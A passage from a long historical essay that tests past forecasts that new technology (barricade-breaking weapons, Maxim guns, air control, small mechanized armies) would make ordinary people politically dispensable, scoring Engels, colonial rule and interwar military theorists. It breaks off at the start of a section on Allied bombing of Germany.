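# Past predictions that technology would make ordinary people politically dispensable

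## What political dispensability means and how to score a forecast of it

Political dispensability is a condition in which rulers lose little or nothing if most people refuse to fight, work, pay, enforce or obey. Since the late nineteenth century, soldiers, novelists, economists and revolutionaries have forecast that a new machine would bring it about. The machine has changed over time, from the machine gun through the bomber, the atomic bomb and the automated factory to the drone and general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of work, including work they were not built for), but the reasoning has changed less. The forecasters argue that when a machine takes over something rulers needed people for, the rulers stop needing those people, who then lose their political influence.

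### Four channels of dependence

Rulers depend on ordinary people as soldiers, workers, taxpayers, enforcers, officials and compliant subjects, and this dependence is easiest to see when people refuse these roles. In *Tearing at the Seams*, von Knebel (2026) reviews the research on why democracies arose and finds that elites often shared power because they needed recruits for mass armies, taxes to pay for wars or an educated workforce. Von Knebel has some doubt about the workforce explanation, because schooling took decades to produce benefits and did little for any single factory owner.

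In the summer of 1917, Russia's Provisional Government, which had replaced the tsar that spring, wanted men for an offensive it had launched. On 3 July (16 July in the Western calendar), the First Machine Gun Regiment in Petrograd, then the capital, was ordered to send men and arms to the front and started an armed uprising instead. According to *The Petrograd Garrison and the Bolshevik Seizure of Power*, a study of the city's troops, almost no unit in the garrison would come to the government's rescue while the uprising was at its height. The uprising collapsed after word arrived that loyal regiments were on their way from the front.

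Belgian workers struck in April 1893 for the right to vote, and within days parliament gave a vote to every man over 25, with extra votes for men of property or education. In *Introduction to Karl Marx’s The Class Struggles in France 1848 to 1850* (1895), Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels credited the workers with forcing the reform and noted that they later won a quarter of the constituencies.

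The clearest case involving enforcers in the same text is Paris in 1848, where a civic guard of armed citizens stood between the crowd and the army. In February the guard wavered or took the crowd's side, the regular troops also wavered, and the king lost his throne. In June the guard opposed a new uprising from the start, and the uprising failed.

Subjects can refuse by carrying on with what the ruler has forbidden. In 1878 the German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, outlawed the Social Democratic Party's organisation and press, though its candidates could still stand for election. The party's vote fell from 493,000 in 1877 to 312,000 in 1881, then rose to 550,000 in 1884, 763,000 in 1887 and 1,427,000 in 1890, the year the law lapsed.

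One person can belong to more than one channel. A conscript is a soldier at the front and an enforcer when ordered to fire on a crowd at home. A machine that replaces him in one job may be useless in the other.

### Usefulness and leverage

Being needed did not by itself give any of these groups power. Medieval kings depended on the food that peasants grew, yet the peasants were weak. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay about AI, argues that they were too poor, illiterate and scattered to organise and use this leverage. This is only roughly true, since English peasants did march on London in 1381, though they lost. Industrial workers could read, had a little more money and lived close together in towns, so they could all stop work on the same day.

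The essay compresses the point into a formula:

$$\text{Power} \iff (\text{Violence} \lor \text{Work}) \land \text{Coordination}$$

In the essay's model, a group has a say in the political order if, and only if, it can act together and can either fight or withhold necessary work. The Soviet Union looks like a counterexample because its population was literate and industrial but had no political rights to match. The essay attributes this to surveillance and censorship, which had destroyed people's ability to coordinate while their work remained as necessary as ever. Rich countries are also hard to explain, because most of their people now work in services, often in jobs a state could do without, yet these countries did not turn authoritarian as services grew. The essay's explanation is that workers in the material fifth of the French economy can still paralyse France by striking, and everyone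 else benefits from that. The author does not much like this explanation because it is hard to falsify.

The formula also depends on an unstated condition, that a refusal harms the ruler. How much it does so depends on what the ruler has in reserve. The Provisional Government survived the machine gunners' rising because it could call on other regiments. A government that lives on oil revenue can withstand a tax strike that would bankrupt one that depends on taxes. People therefore have leverage only when they are useful, can withhold that usefulness together, and would harm the ruler by doing so.

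New technology could remove any of these. A robot might do the work, a surveillance system might stop people from organizing, and a railway might bring in replacements from places with less unrest. A forecaster can therefore predict the technology correctly but misjudge its effect on people's power, or correctly predict what happens to their power when the technology has little to do with it.

### The scoring method

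The scoring splits each forecast into three parts. The technical premise is what the machine will be able to do, the dependence premise is that rulers will therefore need fewer people, and the political conclusion is that ordinary people will therefore lose power. The second and third parts must come true for the reason the forecast gives, so a forecast about automation gets no credit for rights that people lose to a foreign occupier. Each part also has a date by which it should have come true. A forecast is a hit if all three parts came true in time, a miss if none did, and a partial hit otherwise.

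Few forecasters give dates, so most forecasts need an assigned deadline. If the author named a year, that year is the deadline. If not, the deadline is the date the author gave for the same development in another text from about the same time. Otherwise, it is thirty years after publication, roughly a generation. Thirty years is only a convention, so if a nearby cut-off would change the result, the score should give both results. Any part of a forecast that came true after the deadline counts as a miss, with the year it came true noted. For claims about the present, the deadline is the publication date. Claims of permanence ("never again", "for good") have no deadline and fail at the first clear counterexample.

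Wording is the harder problem, because many forecasts come with conditions. Some conditions, such as "if the troops obey," can be checked. A forecast with such a condition should be tested both with and without it, to see how much the forecast depends on it. The scorer should ignore conditions such as "unless other factors intervene," which fit every possible outcome. Any part of a forecast that no possible event could contradict is left unscored rather than counted as a hit.

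### A worked example: Engels and the barricades

In March 1895, Engels wrote an introduction to a new edition of Marx's articles on the French revolution of 1848. Crowds had put up barricades across Europe in 1848 and had won in several capitals, at least for a while. Engels thought barricade fighting had since become largely outdated, mostly for technical reasons.

Soldiers in 1848 carried smooth-bore, muzzle-loading muskets. Engels reckoned that the magazine rifle of 1895 shot four times as far, ten times as fast and ten times as accurately. A single percussion shell could demolish the best barricade, and sappers who had once broken through house walls with pickaxes now had dynamite. Paris and Berlin had grown less than fourfold since 1848, but their garrisons had grown by more than that, and railways could more than double a garrison in 24 hours and turn it into a huge army in 48. Insurgents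 could no longer make their own ammunition from powder and lead, because each modern rifle took its own factory-made cartridge, and the new city districts had long, straight, broad streets that suited artillery.

Besides this technical premise, Engels's forecast has a dependence premise, which is narrower than in most forecasts of dispensability. He pointed out that conscription had produced armies counted in millions, so he did not think that governments needed fewer people overall. He claimed only that a government with such an army no longer had to fear a hostile crowd in its own capital, provided the troops were willing to fight. Even in 1848, insurgents had hardly ever beaten troops in a straight fight. They won when the soldiers would not act or the officers lost their nerve, and barricades had mattered mainly as a way of holding out until that happened. Engels had been blunter in his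 *Letter to Paul Lafargue, November 3, 1892*, in which he told Lafargue, a French socialist and Marx's son-in-law, that the era of barricades had "gone for good". Even there he kept the condition, adding that resistance was madness "if the military fight".

Engels concluded that workers should give up street fighting and use the ballot. The German party already won more than a quarter of the votes, and he expected it to win over most of the lower middle class and small peasantry by the end of the century and become the decisive power. He had been more exact three years earlier in *Socialism in Germany*, where he predicted three and a half to four million socialist votes by 1900, a socialist majority in the German army by the same year, and victory in about ten years if peace held.

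Within weeks, people disagreed about how widely Engels meant the advice to apply. The 1895 printings of his introduction left out several militant passages, including a sentence telling readers to remember the barricade's effect on soldiers when considering future street fighting. After the party newspaper ran an even more selective extract, he complained in a letter, *Engels To Kautsky*, that it made him look like "a peaceful worshipper of legality at any price". In another letter, in the *Marx-Engels Correspondence 1895*, he limited the peaceful tactics to the Germany of that moment and warned that they might not suit even Germany for long. The historian Gerd Callesen, in *Engels on Revolutionary Tactics, 1889-1895*, warns against treating the introduction as a political testament. He cites an 1893 letter in which Engels wrote that barricades might still help to start a revolution if 30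 to 40 per cent of the soldiers had turned socialist.

Events in Petrograd in February 1917 tested all this. The garrison had somewhere between 215,000 and 300,000 men in and around the city. In the revolution of 1905 it had stayed loyal and saved the monarchy. A strike began on 23 February, and within three days it was nearly a general strike. Leon Trotsky wrote the fullest street-level account, though he was not neutral, since he was a leader of the Bolsheviks, the party that took power that October. He writes that on 26 February the troops obeyed orders to shoot and killed about forty people by the official count. The crowds hid in courtyards and came out again when the firing stopped. That afternoon a few workers ran to the barracks of the Pavlovsky regiment and told the soldiers that men in their own uniform were shooting at the people. By six o'clock one company had marched out without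 permission to bring its comrades back.

Other troops surrounded the company and arrested nineteen of its men. But during the night a training unit of the Volynsky regiment, which had also fired on the crowd, decided not to do so again, and in the morning its men shot their commander dead. Regiment after regiment joined the revolt that day. *This Day In History*, a History channel page, says about 150,000 soldiers, which it takes to be the entire garrison, joined within 24 hours (estimates differ depending on which units they include).

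The tsar's soldiers changed between 1905 and 1917, though their rifles had not got worse. The guards regiments had once been specially trained units, but the army lost that trained core in the campaigns of 1914 to 1916. Poorly trained wartime recruits replaced them. Most were peasants, and many had already been wounded at the front. The tsar, Nicholas II, had no other effective force to send. Taylor, in *The Army and the Revolution, 1917*, counts fewer than 10,000 gendarmes in the whole empire, lightly armed and better suited to surveillance than to fighting. The generals would not support Nicholas either, because they feared that the disorder would spread to the front.

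The technical premise counts as correct. Crowds scattered when soldiers fired, and on the 27th officers with machine guns drove off workers who tried to reach another regiment's barracks. Railways also had the effect Engels expected, but only in July, when the approach of troops from the front helped end the machine gunners' rising.

On the dependence premise, Engels's forecast is a hit if his condition is counted, because he had named the soldiers' refusal as the exception, and a miss if it is not. Nicholas could not hold his capital against its inhabitants because the army he needed came from the same population and listened to it. Engels had seen that weakness by 1884, when he wrote in a letter, *Engels to Paul Lafargue*, that with modern weapons a revolution was bound to begin in the army. He expected socialist recruits to start it, but party membership seems to have mattered little in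 Petrograd. By mid-May, after weeks of open recruiting, the Bolsheviks' military organisation had well over a thousand members in the city, still a small fraction of the garrison, though the rival Socialist-Revolutionaries had a wider following among the peasant soldiers.

The political conclusion is a miss. A street rising brought down a monarchy in five days at the start of a revolution, when Engels thought street fighting would be rarest. One case cannot refute a claim about frequency, and he was right that barricades would not win the revolution. His predictions about the ballot, which gave dates, were less accurate. The German party polled about 2.1 million votes in 1898 and did not pass four million until 1912. He expected the army to have a socialist majority by 1900, but it mobilised on command in 1914. The Social Democrats took office in November 1918, after sailors and soldiers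 had mutinied.

The forecast is therefore a partial hit with or without the condition, but the thirty-year limit does affect one of the marks. A scorer who considered only events through 1905 would have marked the dependence premise correct even without the condition, because in that year the garrison obeyed and the monarchy survived.

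## Colonial firepower and the expectation of lasting rule, 1880s to 1970s

Engels was writing about troops who faced crowds from their own country, and in Petrograd such troops changed sides. European governments seemed to face less of that risk in their colonies, where their soldiers seldom shared a language with the people they fought. From the 1880s the soldiers also had the Maxim gun, the first fully automatic machine gun, which fired about 600 rounds a minute. Many Europeans assumed that with such weapons a few of them could rule large populations indefinitely. After the First World War, British ministers and air officers hoped that aircraft would make this possible with even fewer troops.

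Hardly anyone set this expectation out as an argument, and its best-known statement comes from a satire, Hilaire Belloc's poem about African exploration, *The Modern Traveller* (1898). When an expedition's caravan mutinies, its leader, Captain Blood, murmurs, "Whatever happens, we have got / The Maxim Gun, and they have not." After a few shootings and hangings, the rest of the caravan becomes devoted to him. Belloc was mocking a confidence he expected readers to recognise, so the couplet is evidence of that attitude rather than a forecast of his own. Even with the gun, Blood cannot kill the whole caravan, because he needs people to carry the luggage.

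### Firepower on the battlefield

The battle of Omdurman, fought in Sudan on 2 September 1898, seemed to prove Blood right. Herbert Kitchener commanded about 8,000 British soldiers and more than 17,000 Egyptians and Sudanese. His opponent, the Khalifa Abdallahi, ruled the Islamic state that had driven Egypt out of Sudan in the 1880s. The Khalifa sent some 50,000 men to attack over open ground. Artillery, rifles and Maxims killed roughly 11,000 of them, while fewer than fifty of Kitchener's men died. Winston Churchill, who rode in a cavalry charge there, called the battle a triumph of "the arms of science over barbarians".

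Callwell (1906) took a more cautious view in *Small Wars*, which the British army used as a textbook on colonial campaigns. He thought machine guns had a "tremendous" effect against massed rushes. Earlier in 1898, on the Atbara river, four of them had fired 4,000 rounds and kept the Khalifa's horsemen from charging home. But older models had jammed in battle after battle, and even a reliable gun needed an open field of fire and a dense target. *Small Wars* says that both were usually lacking in hills and thick bush.

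Callwell also did not promise that victory would last. He argued in *Small Wars* that regular armies won the battles but their opponents had the strategic advantage, because the opponents needed no supply lines and could scatter after a defeat and regroup. The Algerian leader Abd el-Kader had kept the French army busy for years in this way. Callwell advised regular armies to seek battle, where they were stronger, at nearly every opportunity. He listed the suppression of insurrections in his table of contents as "a frequent sequel to conquest and annexation".

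Colonial military superiority also depended on Belloc's second line, "and they have not", and that condition had already failed once. At Adwa in 1896, an Ethiopian army with modern rifles and artillery destroyed an Italian one. According to Callwell, the Italian commanders did not know that an effectively armed force five times the size of theirs was within a few miles. Other peoples could also buy or capture rifles, and George Orwell later built a theory on that possibility.

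### Air control in Iraq

In the 1920s the aeroplane replaced the machine gun as the weapon expected to secure colonial rule. Britain had taken Mesopotamia, now Iraq, from the Ottoman Empire and was keeping about 102,000 imperial troops there at a cost of some £30 million a year. A large revolt in 1920 added to the burden. Churchill, by then the minister responsible for both the army and the air force, thought that a few aircraft and some locally raised troops could replace a big British garrison. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force (RAF), had argued similarly since 1919.

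They had an encouraging precedent. Early in 1920 a dozen aircraft had bombed the forts of a rebel leader in Somaliland, and local camel troops had helped to chase his followers into the interior, all for about £80,000. The RAF offered to control Iraq for £5 to 6 million a year, when officials expected the army to cost £25 million. It had a strong motive to keep its estimate low, because it had been a separate service only since April 1918 and, as Corum points out in *Air Control*, was fighting to survive as an institution.

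The RAF took command in Iraq in 1922. Its usual method was to warn a defiant village or tribe, often by leaflet, and then to bomb houses, crops and livestock until the leaders gave in. This was much more limited than the bombing of capital cities that European theorists imagined. Spending fell steeply during the decade, partly because of aircraft and partly because cheaper local soldiers replaced British ones. Besides eight squadrons and four companies of armoured cars, the RAF commander had Indian army brigades and about 15,000 Iraqi levies and police.

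Air control also depended on people on the ground who were not counted in its budget. A pilot could burn a village that had not paid its taxes, but somebody had to assess the tax, collect it and report who had refused. Britain made Faisal, an Arab, king of Iraq in 1921 and governed through his ministers, clerks, police, and tribal shaikhs whose authority it strengthened. Iraq became formally independent in 1932, but the RAF kept its bases, which helped Britain defeat a hostile Iraqi government in 1941. Iraqi army officers overthrew the monarchy in 1958, and the last British airmen left the following year.

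### The people who did the ruling

Iraq was typical in this respect. Around 1900 the Indian Civil Service, the corps that ran British India, had about a thousand members, nearly all of them British, in a country of almost 300 million people. Indian soldiers outnumbered British ones by about two to one, and Indians filled almost all the lower posts in the police, courts and tax offices. In Northern Nigeria, African soldiers under British officers used Maxim guns to conquer the cities of Kano and Sokoto in 1903. The British governor, Frederick Lugard, then left Muslim emirs in place to collect taxes and judge disputes, because he had nobody else to do it. Even at Omdurman, two-thirds of the victorious army came from Egypt and Sudan.

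The historian Ronald Robinson turned this pattern into a theory in 1972. He argued that European empires rested on bargains with local elites, who kept order in return for office, protection or trade. When rulers ran out of people willing to make such bargains, they had to leave or fight a war they could not sustain. Colonial rule thus needed few Europeans but many other people. A chief who had seen a machine gun used would settle for less, but colonial rulers still needed chiefs to keep order.

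Local soldiers and officials could also organise and refuse to cooperate. In 1919 Egyptians rose against the British occupation, and railway workers and government clerks went on strike. British troops easily put down the rising. Yet Britain could find no prominent Egyptian politicians willing to govern on the old terms, so in 1922 it declared Egypt independent, though it kept control of defence and the Suez Canal.

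### Why governments began to lose

In *Rage against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) used statistics to test whether machines made this dependence worse. They collected 286 insurgencies fought between 1800 and 2005. Each had at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side, and involved guerrilla warfare, meaning hit-and-run attacks by small groups that also sought civilian support. They counted a government as winning only if it destroyed the insurgency or ended the war without making political concessions.

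Great powers won nearly 81 per cent of these wars before the First World War and 40 per cent after it. Other states won 80 per cent before and 33 per cent after. Win rates fell while armies were acquiring more machines, the opposite of what Captain Blood would have expected.

Lyall and Wilson's explanation starts with supplies. Nineteenth-century armies got much of their food and fodder where they fought, by buying, requisitioning or looting it. This was often brutal, but it brought soldiers into constant contact with villagers, and they learned who held power, who hated whom and who might change sides. A mechanized army needs fuel and spare parts from home, has fewer infantry, lives on large bases and crosses the country in vehicles. It therefore learns less about the people around it, cannot tell insurgents from bystanders and punishes the wrong ones, which drives more people to join the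 insurgents.

To test this, Lyall and Wilson divided the number of soldiers in a state's forces by its number of tanks and other armoured vehicles in the year before each war. They sorted the results into four bands, from more than 834 soldiers per vehicle down to between 11 and 108. Their main model controlled for

- how democratic the government was, its national power and its energy use per head;
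- whether the insurgents had foreign aid or sanctuary, and whether the government was a foreign occupier;
- the height of the terrain and the distance from the capital.

For wars after 1945, they added trade and the number of local languages. In other versions, they allowed for the Cold War, differences between decades and regions, and unusually successful or unsuccessful countries.

In wars from 1918 on, moving from the least to the most mechanized band was associated with a 50 per cent drop in the expected chance of a government victory. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 89 per cent. The pattern was similar for helicopters. After 1945, governments that deployed more than 25 of them won 4 of 32 wars, while the others won 41 of 103. The result holds within decades, so change over time is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

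It has other weaknesses, though. The measure counts a country's whole arsenal, so tanks stationed in Germany make a French army in Africa look mechanized. Governments may also send helicopters to wars that are already going badly. The information mechanism also fits awkwardly with what officers wrote at the time. In *Small Wars*, Callwell complained that regular forces often worked "very much in the dark", without reliable maps, guides or estimates of enemy strength. He was thinking mainly of invasions, and an army that stayed for years might have learned more. He also praised the intelligence work before Omdurman. Still, he describes nineteenth-century armies as much less well informed than Lyall and Wilson do.

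They looked for the mechanism by comparing two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division had ten soldiers per vehicle and the 101st Air Assault Division nearly 68. The 101st sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot, and weekly tips from residents rose from none in May 2003 to about 370 by January 2004. It arrested an average of eleven people a day, against 33 for the 4th. The army's inspector general criticised the 4th for seizing whole villages. The 101st recorded about five attacks a day, while the 4th had the highest known rate of any American division. But foot patrols put soldiers at greater risk, and the 101st lost 84 soldiers while the 4th lost 34.

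Lyall and Wilson call this comparison suggestive, and the evidence supports nothing stronger. The 4th Division's area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace. The "light" division also had 161 helicopters to the 4th's 96, although the study elsewhere treats helicopters as a sign of mechanization. *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment*, by an army officer named Van Wie and a colleague, describes a heavy American brigade that did well in the Iraqi city of Ramadi in 2006 and 2007. The brigade used tanks to clear the insurgents out, then set up twelve outposts and patrolled more on foot, and violence fell. The paper concludes that how commanders use their troops matters more than how many vehicles they have.

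The political scientist Paul MacDonald offered a different explanation in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion* (2013). He argued that colonial powers won in the nineteenth century because they could recruit local collaborators and because people at home thought empire profitable and legitimate. In the twentieth century collaborators became scarce, profits fell and fewer people at home or abroad accepted the right of one nation to rule another. If he is right, tanks may have had little to do with the change. One of Lyall and Wilson's own results supports him. Being a foreign occupier made no clear difference to a government's chances of winning before 1918, but afterwards it was associated with a 59 per cent drop. MacDonald's explanation applies less well to governments that had no empire and were fighting rebels at home, as many of the non-great powers were. Legitimacy is also difficult to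 measure separately from the defeats that destroy it.

In *Rage and the Machines*, Mehrl (2023) tested part of Lyall and Wilson's proposed mechanism. If mechanized armies cannot tell insurgents from bystanders, they should kill more civilians. Mehrl compared changes in armoured vehicles per hundred ground soldiers with changes in deliberate killings of civilians within conflicts from 1989 to 2016. He found no clear relationship between armour and deliberate killings by governments, or between armour and deaths of civilians caught in the fighting. Rebels, however, killed more civilians when the government had more armour, perhaps because they were losing ground and resorted to coercion. Mehrl suggests that an army's gain in fighting power offsets its loss of information. His findings weaken the case for Lyall and Wilson's mechanism but do not overturn their main result, because his data cover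 killings rather than victories and begin after nearly all the colonial wars had ended.

None of these studies measures how secure colonial rule was. A list of guerrilla wars omits the places where chiefs and clerks kept the peace, as well as colonies such as the Gold Coast, now Ghana, which became independent in 1957 after strikes, boycotts and elections.

### Algeria and Portugal

Two late colonial wars threatened the governments fighting them. In Algeria, France sent more than 400,000 troops against the National Liberation Front (FLN) and used helicopters on a scale no army had tried before. By 1960 it had broken up most of the FLN's larger units inside Algeria. Lyall and Wilson cite the FLN as an example of militarily weak rebels who won by influencing politics in France.

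In May 1958 French army officers and settlers in Algiers defied the government in Paris and threatened to land paratroopers on the mainland. The Fourth Republic collapsed, and Charles de Gaulle took office. When he moved towards granting Algeria independence, four retired generals seized Algiers in April 1961. De Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio. Conscripts heard him on transistor sets and refused to follow the generals, and the revolt failed within days. Algeria became independent in July 1962.

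Portugal's dictatorship, in power since a 1926 coup, held on to its colonies longer. From 1961 it fought in Angola, then also in Guinea and Mozambique, mostly with light infantry, much as Lyall and Wilson would have advised. A country of about nine million people kept well over 100,000 soldiers in Africa, and by the end roughly half of them were Africans. Young Portuguese emigrated to escape the draft, and the military academy could not fill its places. In Guinea the rebels got Soviet anti-aircraft missiles in 1973 and began to shoot down the aircraft that scattered garrisons relied on.

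That year, short of officers, the government made it easier for former conscripts to join the permanent officer corps. Career captains objected to losing seniority. Their protest grew into the Armed Forces Movement, whose members had also decided that the wars could not be won. On 25 April 1974 they overthrew the dictatorship in less than a day. When a loyal brigadier in Lisbon ordered a tank crew to fire on a rebel column, the crew refused. By November 1975 all of Portugal's African colonies were independent.

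### The score

The technical premise was correct that colonial firepower could win open battles, as it did at Omdurman, and that aircraft could punish villages cheaply. It held only while opponents massed in the open and lacked modern weapons. Ethiopians with modern weapons had already defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896.

The dependence premise, that rulers would need fewer people, was right about Europeans but not about people in general. Colonial governments did manage with remarkably few European soldiers, and the RAF needed fewer still in Iraq, but local soldiers, policemen and chiefs did the work instead. One exception to the finding about Europeans was the Portuguese war in Africa, which eventually needed more of them than Portugal could supply.

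The political conclusion is a miss. In 1928, thirty years after Omdurman, it would have looked correct in most of Africa, where colonial subjects had almost no say in government. But colonial rule was expected to continue with no foreseeable end, and that expectation had clearly failed by 1947, when Britain left India. Even in 1928 the reasoning was wrong, because colonial rule still depended on Africans to enforce it. The British claims for Iraq don't count as a miss on lasting rule, because the League of Nations had given Britain the territory on the understanding that it would one day govern itself. Overall, the forecast is a partial hit.

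## Small mechanized armies and bombers, 1918 to 1945

Colonial armies usually fought people without comparable weapons, an advantage the great powers could not count on against each other. Between 1914 and 1918 these powers sent conscript armies of millions into a stalemate that killed more than eight million soldiers. Afterwards several European writers argued that a small number of experts with tanks or aircraft could win the next war before the enemy could mobilise its masses.

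This military argument had political implications, especially in France, where people connected military service with citizenship. The revolutionary government had called up the whole nation in 1793, and republicans still believed in the nation in arms, meaning defence by a mass army of citizens. If a government could win its wars with 100,000 professionals, ordinary men would lose one of their strongest claims on it. Few of the writers drew that conclusion, though some would have welcomed it.

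### Six writers and what they wanted

Oswald Spengler, a German writer on history, predicted in the second volume of *The Decline of the West* (1922) that volunteers eager for war would gradually replace the standing armies of his day, and that "from millions we shall revert to hundreds of thousands". He expected that within two generations the will of these soldiers would prevail over that of everyone who preferred a comfortable life, and the masses would resign themselves to obeying new Caesars.

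Spengler based this prediction on his belief that all civilisations pass through the same stages, not on any machine. He thought the West had reached the stage at which generals took over the Roman republic. His example of ancient China's Warring States fits badly, because he put them at the same stage but described their wars as fought by mass armies that strained the population to the limit. He presented the coming of the Caesars as fate and showed little regret about it.

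J. F. C. Fuller, a British officer who had planned tank operations during the war, based his predictions on machines. In *On Future Warfare* (1928) he imagined a British army of 1946 with 60,000 officers and men and 2,000 fighting machines. In *J.F.C. Fuller* (1999), Smith traces his work partly to horror at the slaughter of British soldiers in France. But Fuller also had a low opinion of the people he wanted to spare. He called the ordinary man "a product of fears and not of facts", and a reviewer in The Spectator (1932) noted his dislike of democracy. Smith writes that he "toyed with" British fascism, but this understates his involvement, since he joined Oswald Mosley's party in 1934 and helped to shape its policy. In his last years, according to a review in The Strategy Bridge, he still blamed the mass call-up of 1793 for turning the wars of kings into wars of peoples, which propaganda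 made almost impossible to settle.

Fuller's friend Basil Liddell Hart wanted wars to kill fewer people and cost less. In *Paris*, Liddell Hart (1925) attacked the nation in arms for its "blind worship of quantity rather than quality". He expected tanks to strike at the enemy's headquarters and supply lines while infantry guarded fortified bases. Aircraft would fly over the enemy's army and hit its cities, railways and factories, and he thought a strong enough blow could paralyse an industrial country within days or hours. He also thought gas might make war more humane, because it could disable people without killing them. He did not want citizens to lose power, and he complained that generals had driven them like sheep in the last war and urged them to take back control of military policy.

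According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the Italian general Giulio Douhet pointed out that one battleship cost as much as about a thousand aircraft, and his reasoning implied that countries should stop investing in armies and navies. An independent air force would attack as soon as war broke out. In *The Command of the Air* (1921), Douhet predicted that bombed civilians would force their government to make peace before its army had finished mobilising.

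Douhet supported Mussolini, but in his theory the public has great influence over how a war ends. Liddell Hart made a similar assumption and quoted the French marshal Ferdinand Foch's view that bombing might sway public opinion "to the point of disarming the Government". Bombing could win a war by swaying public opinion only if rulers needed their people's consent to keep fighting.

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 long-service volunteers. Hans von Seeckt, who commanded it from 1920 to 1926, came to argue that a mass army could not manoeuvre and would be a target for a few skilled technicians. He still wanted other men to have some military training so that they could defend the country and replace losses. Showalter's *Seeckt, Hans von* describes an army that stood apart from society, kept out of politics and expected to fight outnumbered and win. Seeckt wanted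 independence for the army, but he did not forecast that civilians would lose their political influence.

### The French debate

In 1934 Charles de Gaulle, then a lieutenant colonel, proposed a professional army for France. *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, by Doughty, describes the plan and the reactions to it. At the time, France drafted young men for a year. The standing army trained them and guarded the frontier. If war came, the whole nation would mobilise behind that frontier.

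De Gaulle thought this was too slow for a country whose capital lay so close to its frontiers. He also thought that a nation in arms would fight only when in the gravest danger, while France might want to seize something abroad quickly. He did not believe that a year's training could prepare men for complicated machines. He asked for 100,000 volunteers in six divisions, each with a brigade of tanks, one of infantry and one of artillery, supported by a light armoured division and a brigade of heavy tanks. He called these soldiers "the aristocrats of war", but he admitted that they could not destroy a great power's forces on their own. France would still need reserves, and the professionals would go ahead of the mobilised nation.

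Léon Blum, the leader of the Socialist Party, later said that de Gaulle had combined two ideas that did not belong together, large tank units and a professional army. The first tempted Blum, but he firmly opposed the second. Édouard Daladier, war minister for much of the decade, took almost the same position. He praised de Gaulle's account of armoured warfare but feared that 100,000 professionals might drag France into an "offensive adventure".

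Many on the left also feared the army's politics. They remembered Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, who had used troops to overthrow a republic in 1851 and made himself emperor a year later. Émile Allehaut, a general who favoured mechanization, warned that republicans would see de Gaulle's force as a praetorian army, like the Roman guards who installed and overthrew emperors. He thought it pointless to propose a system that was politically impossible in France.

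The generals had military objections too. Maxime Weygand expected the professionals to take the best men and equipment, leaving the rest of the army as a "resigned militia". Marie-Eugène Debeney predicted that the tank corps would send a brilliant communiqué, fall silent, and then call uselessly for help. Paul Reynaud, de Gaulle's main ally in parliament, proposed a law to create an elite corps, but the proposal looked so much like the original plan that it failed for the same reason.

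Doughty blames de Gaulle for part of what followed. He argues that by tying tanks to a professional army, de Gaulle made it politically impossible to get large tank units in time. That seems too harsh, since Doughty also shows that the high command doubted the value of such units and had ignored earlier proposals for them that did not depend on professional soldiers.

### May 1940 and the mass war that followed

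By Doughty's count, Germany had 2,439 tanks on the western front when it attacked in May 1940, and France had 2,431. Germany grouped its tanks in ten armoured divisions and used most of them together. France scattered three armoured divisions, three mechanized divisions and 27 separate tank battalions among eight armies. The Germans reached the Channel in ten days, and France signed an armistice in June. The Allies also contributed to the defeat by sending many of their best mobile units north into Belgium.

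De Gaulle had been right about massing tanks, but Germany won with large tank units in a conscript army rather than a professional one, a combination Blum had found tempting. Hitler had announced the return of conscription on 16 March 1935, the day after Blum attacked de Gaulle's book in parliament. Only ten of the roughly 140 divisions that Germany assembled in the west were armoured, and most of the others marched on foot and moved their supplies by horse.

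Victory in France encouraged Hitler to think he could win the whole war this way. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official inquiry, found that he had hoped to make up for Germany's lack of numbers with highly trained striking forces that would defeat each opponent before it was ready. He expected to beat the Soviet Union in four months, and by September 1941 was confident enough to order large cuts in arms production. The Soviet Union lost more than three million soldiers that year, dead or captured, but it had the space to retreat and the people to raise new armies. After the German defeat outside Moscow, both sides needed all the men and weapons they could get.

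Approximate numbers who served in the armed forces:

| Country | First World War | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.7 million | 16 million |
| Russia, later the Soviet Union | 15 million | 34 million |
| Germany | 13 million | 18 million |

The comparison is rough because the United States spent only 19 months in the first war, and the later German figure includes men from Austria and other annexed territory. Still, all three countries put more people in uniform in the second war, when they had many tanks and bombers, than in the first, when they had few.

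Tanks and aircraft needed many people besides their crews. A tank had a crew of four or five, but an American armoured division in 1944 had about 10,900 men for 263 tanks, or about 41 men per tank. At their peak, the Allied air forces fighting Germany had some 28,000 combat aircraft and 1.3 million men in combat commands, according to the survey's summary report, reprinted in Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987). That is about 46 men per aircraft, excluding factory workers.

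In 1943 Soviet plants used about 3,700 hours of labour to build a T-34 tank and 12,500 to build an Il-4 bomber, or roughly one and a half years of one worker's time for the tank and five years for the bomber. These figures leave out much of the work done by miners, steelworkers and outside suppliers. The American aircraft industry, including engine makers and many suppliers, employed about 2.1 million people at its peak in late 1943. It built about 86,000 aircraft that year, or one for every 24 workers.

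Tanks took so little labour to build that the major powers could make tens of thousands of them, and each one needed a crew, mechanics and fuel. A reviewer in The Spectator (1928) partly foresaw this when he asked how long Britain's rivals would let it keep a lead in armour and warned that armies of machines would "bankrupt Europe". A small mechanized army has an advantage only until its opponent mechanizes too, and then numbers matter again.

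Some of the people governments needed could bargain. In 1941 A. Philip Randolph, who led a union of black railway porters, threatened to bring 100,000 marchers to Washington. A week before the planned march, President Roosevelt banned racial discrimination in defence industries, and Randolph called off the march. Enforcement was weak, but Roosevelt had made a concession he had been resisting. Soviet and German workers were needed at least as much but could not organise, and they won nothing similar.

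### Bombing and the German public

Germany was the main test of the idea that bombed civilians would force their rulers to make peace. Allied aircraft dropped almost 2.7 million tons of bombs in the European war. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the bombing killed some 300,000 German civilians and made 7.5 million people homeless. Its investigators inspected several hundred factories, towns and cities and questioned thousands of Germans.

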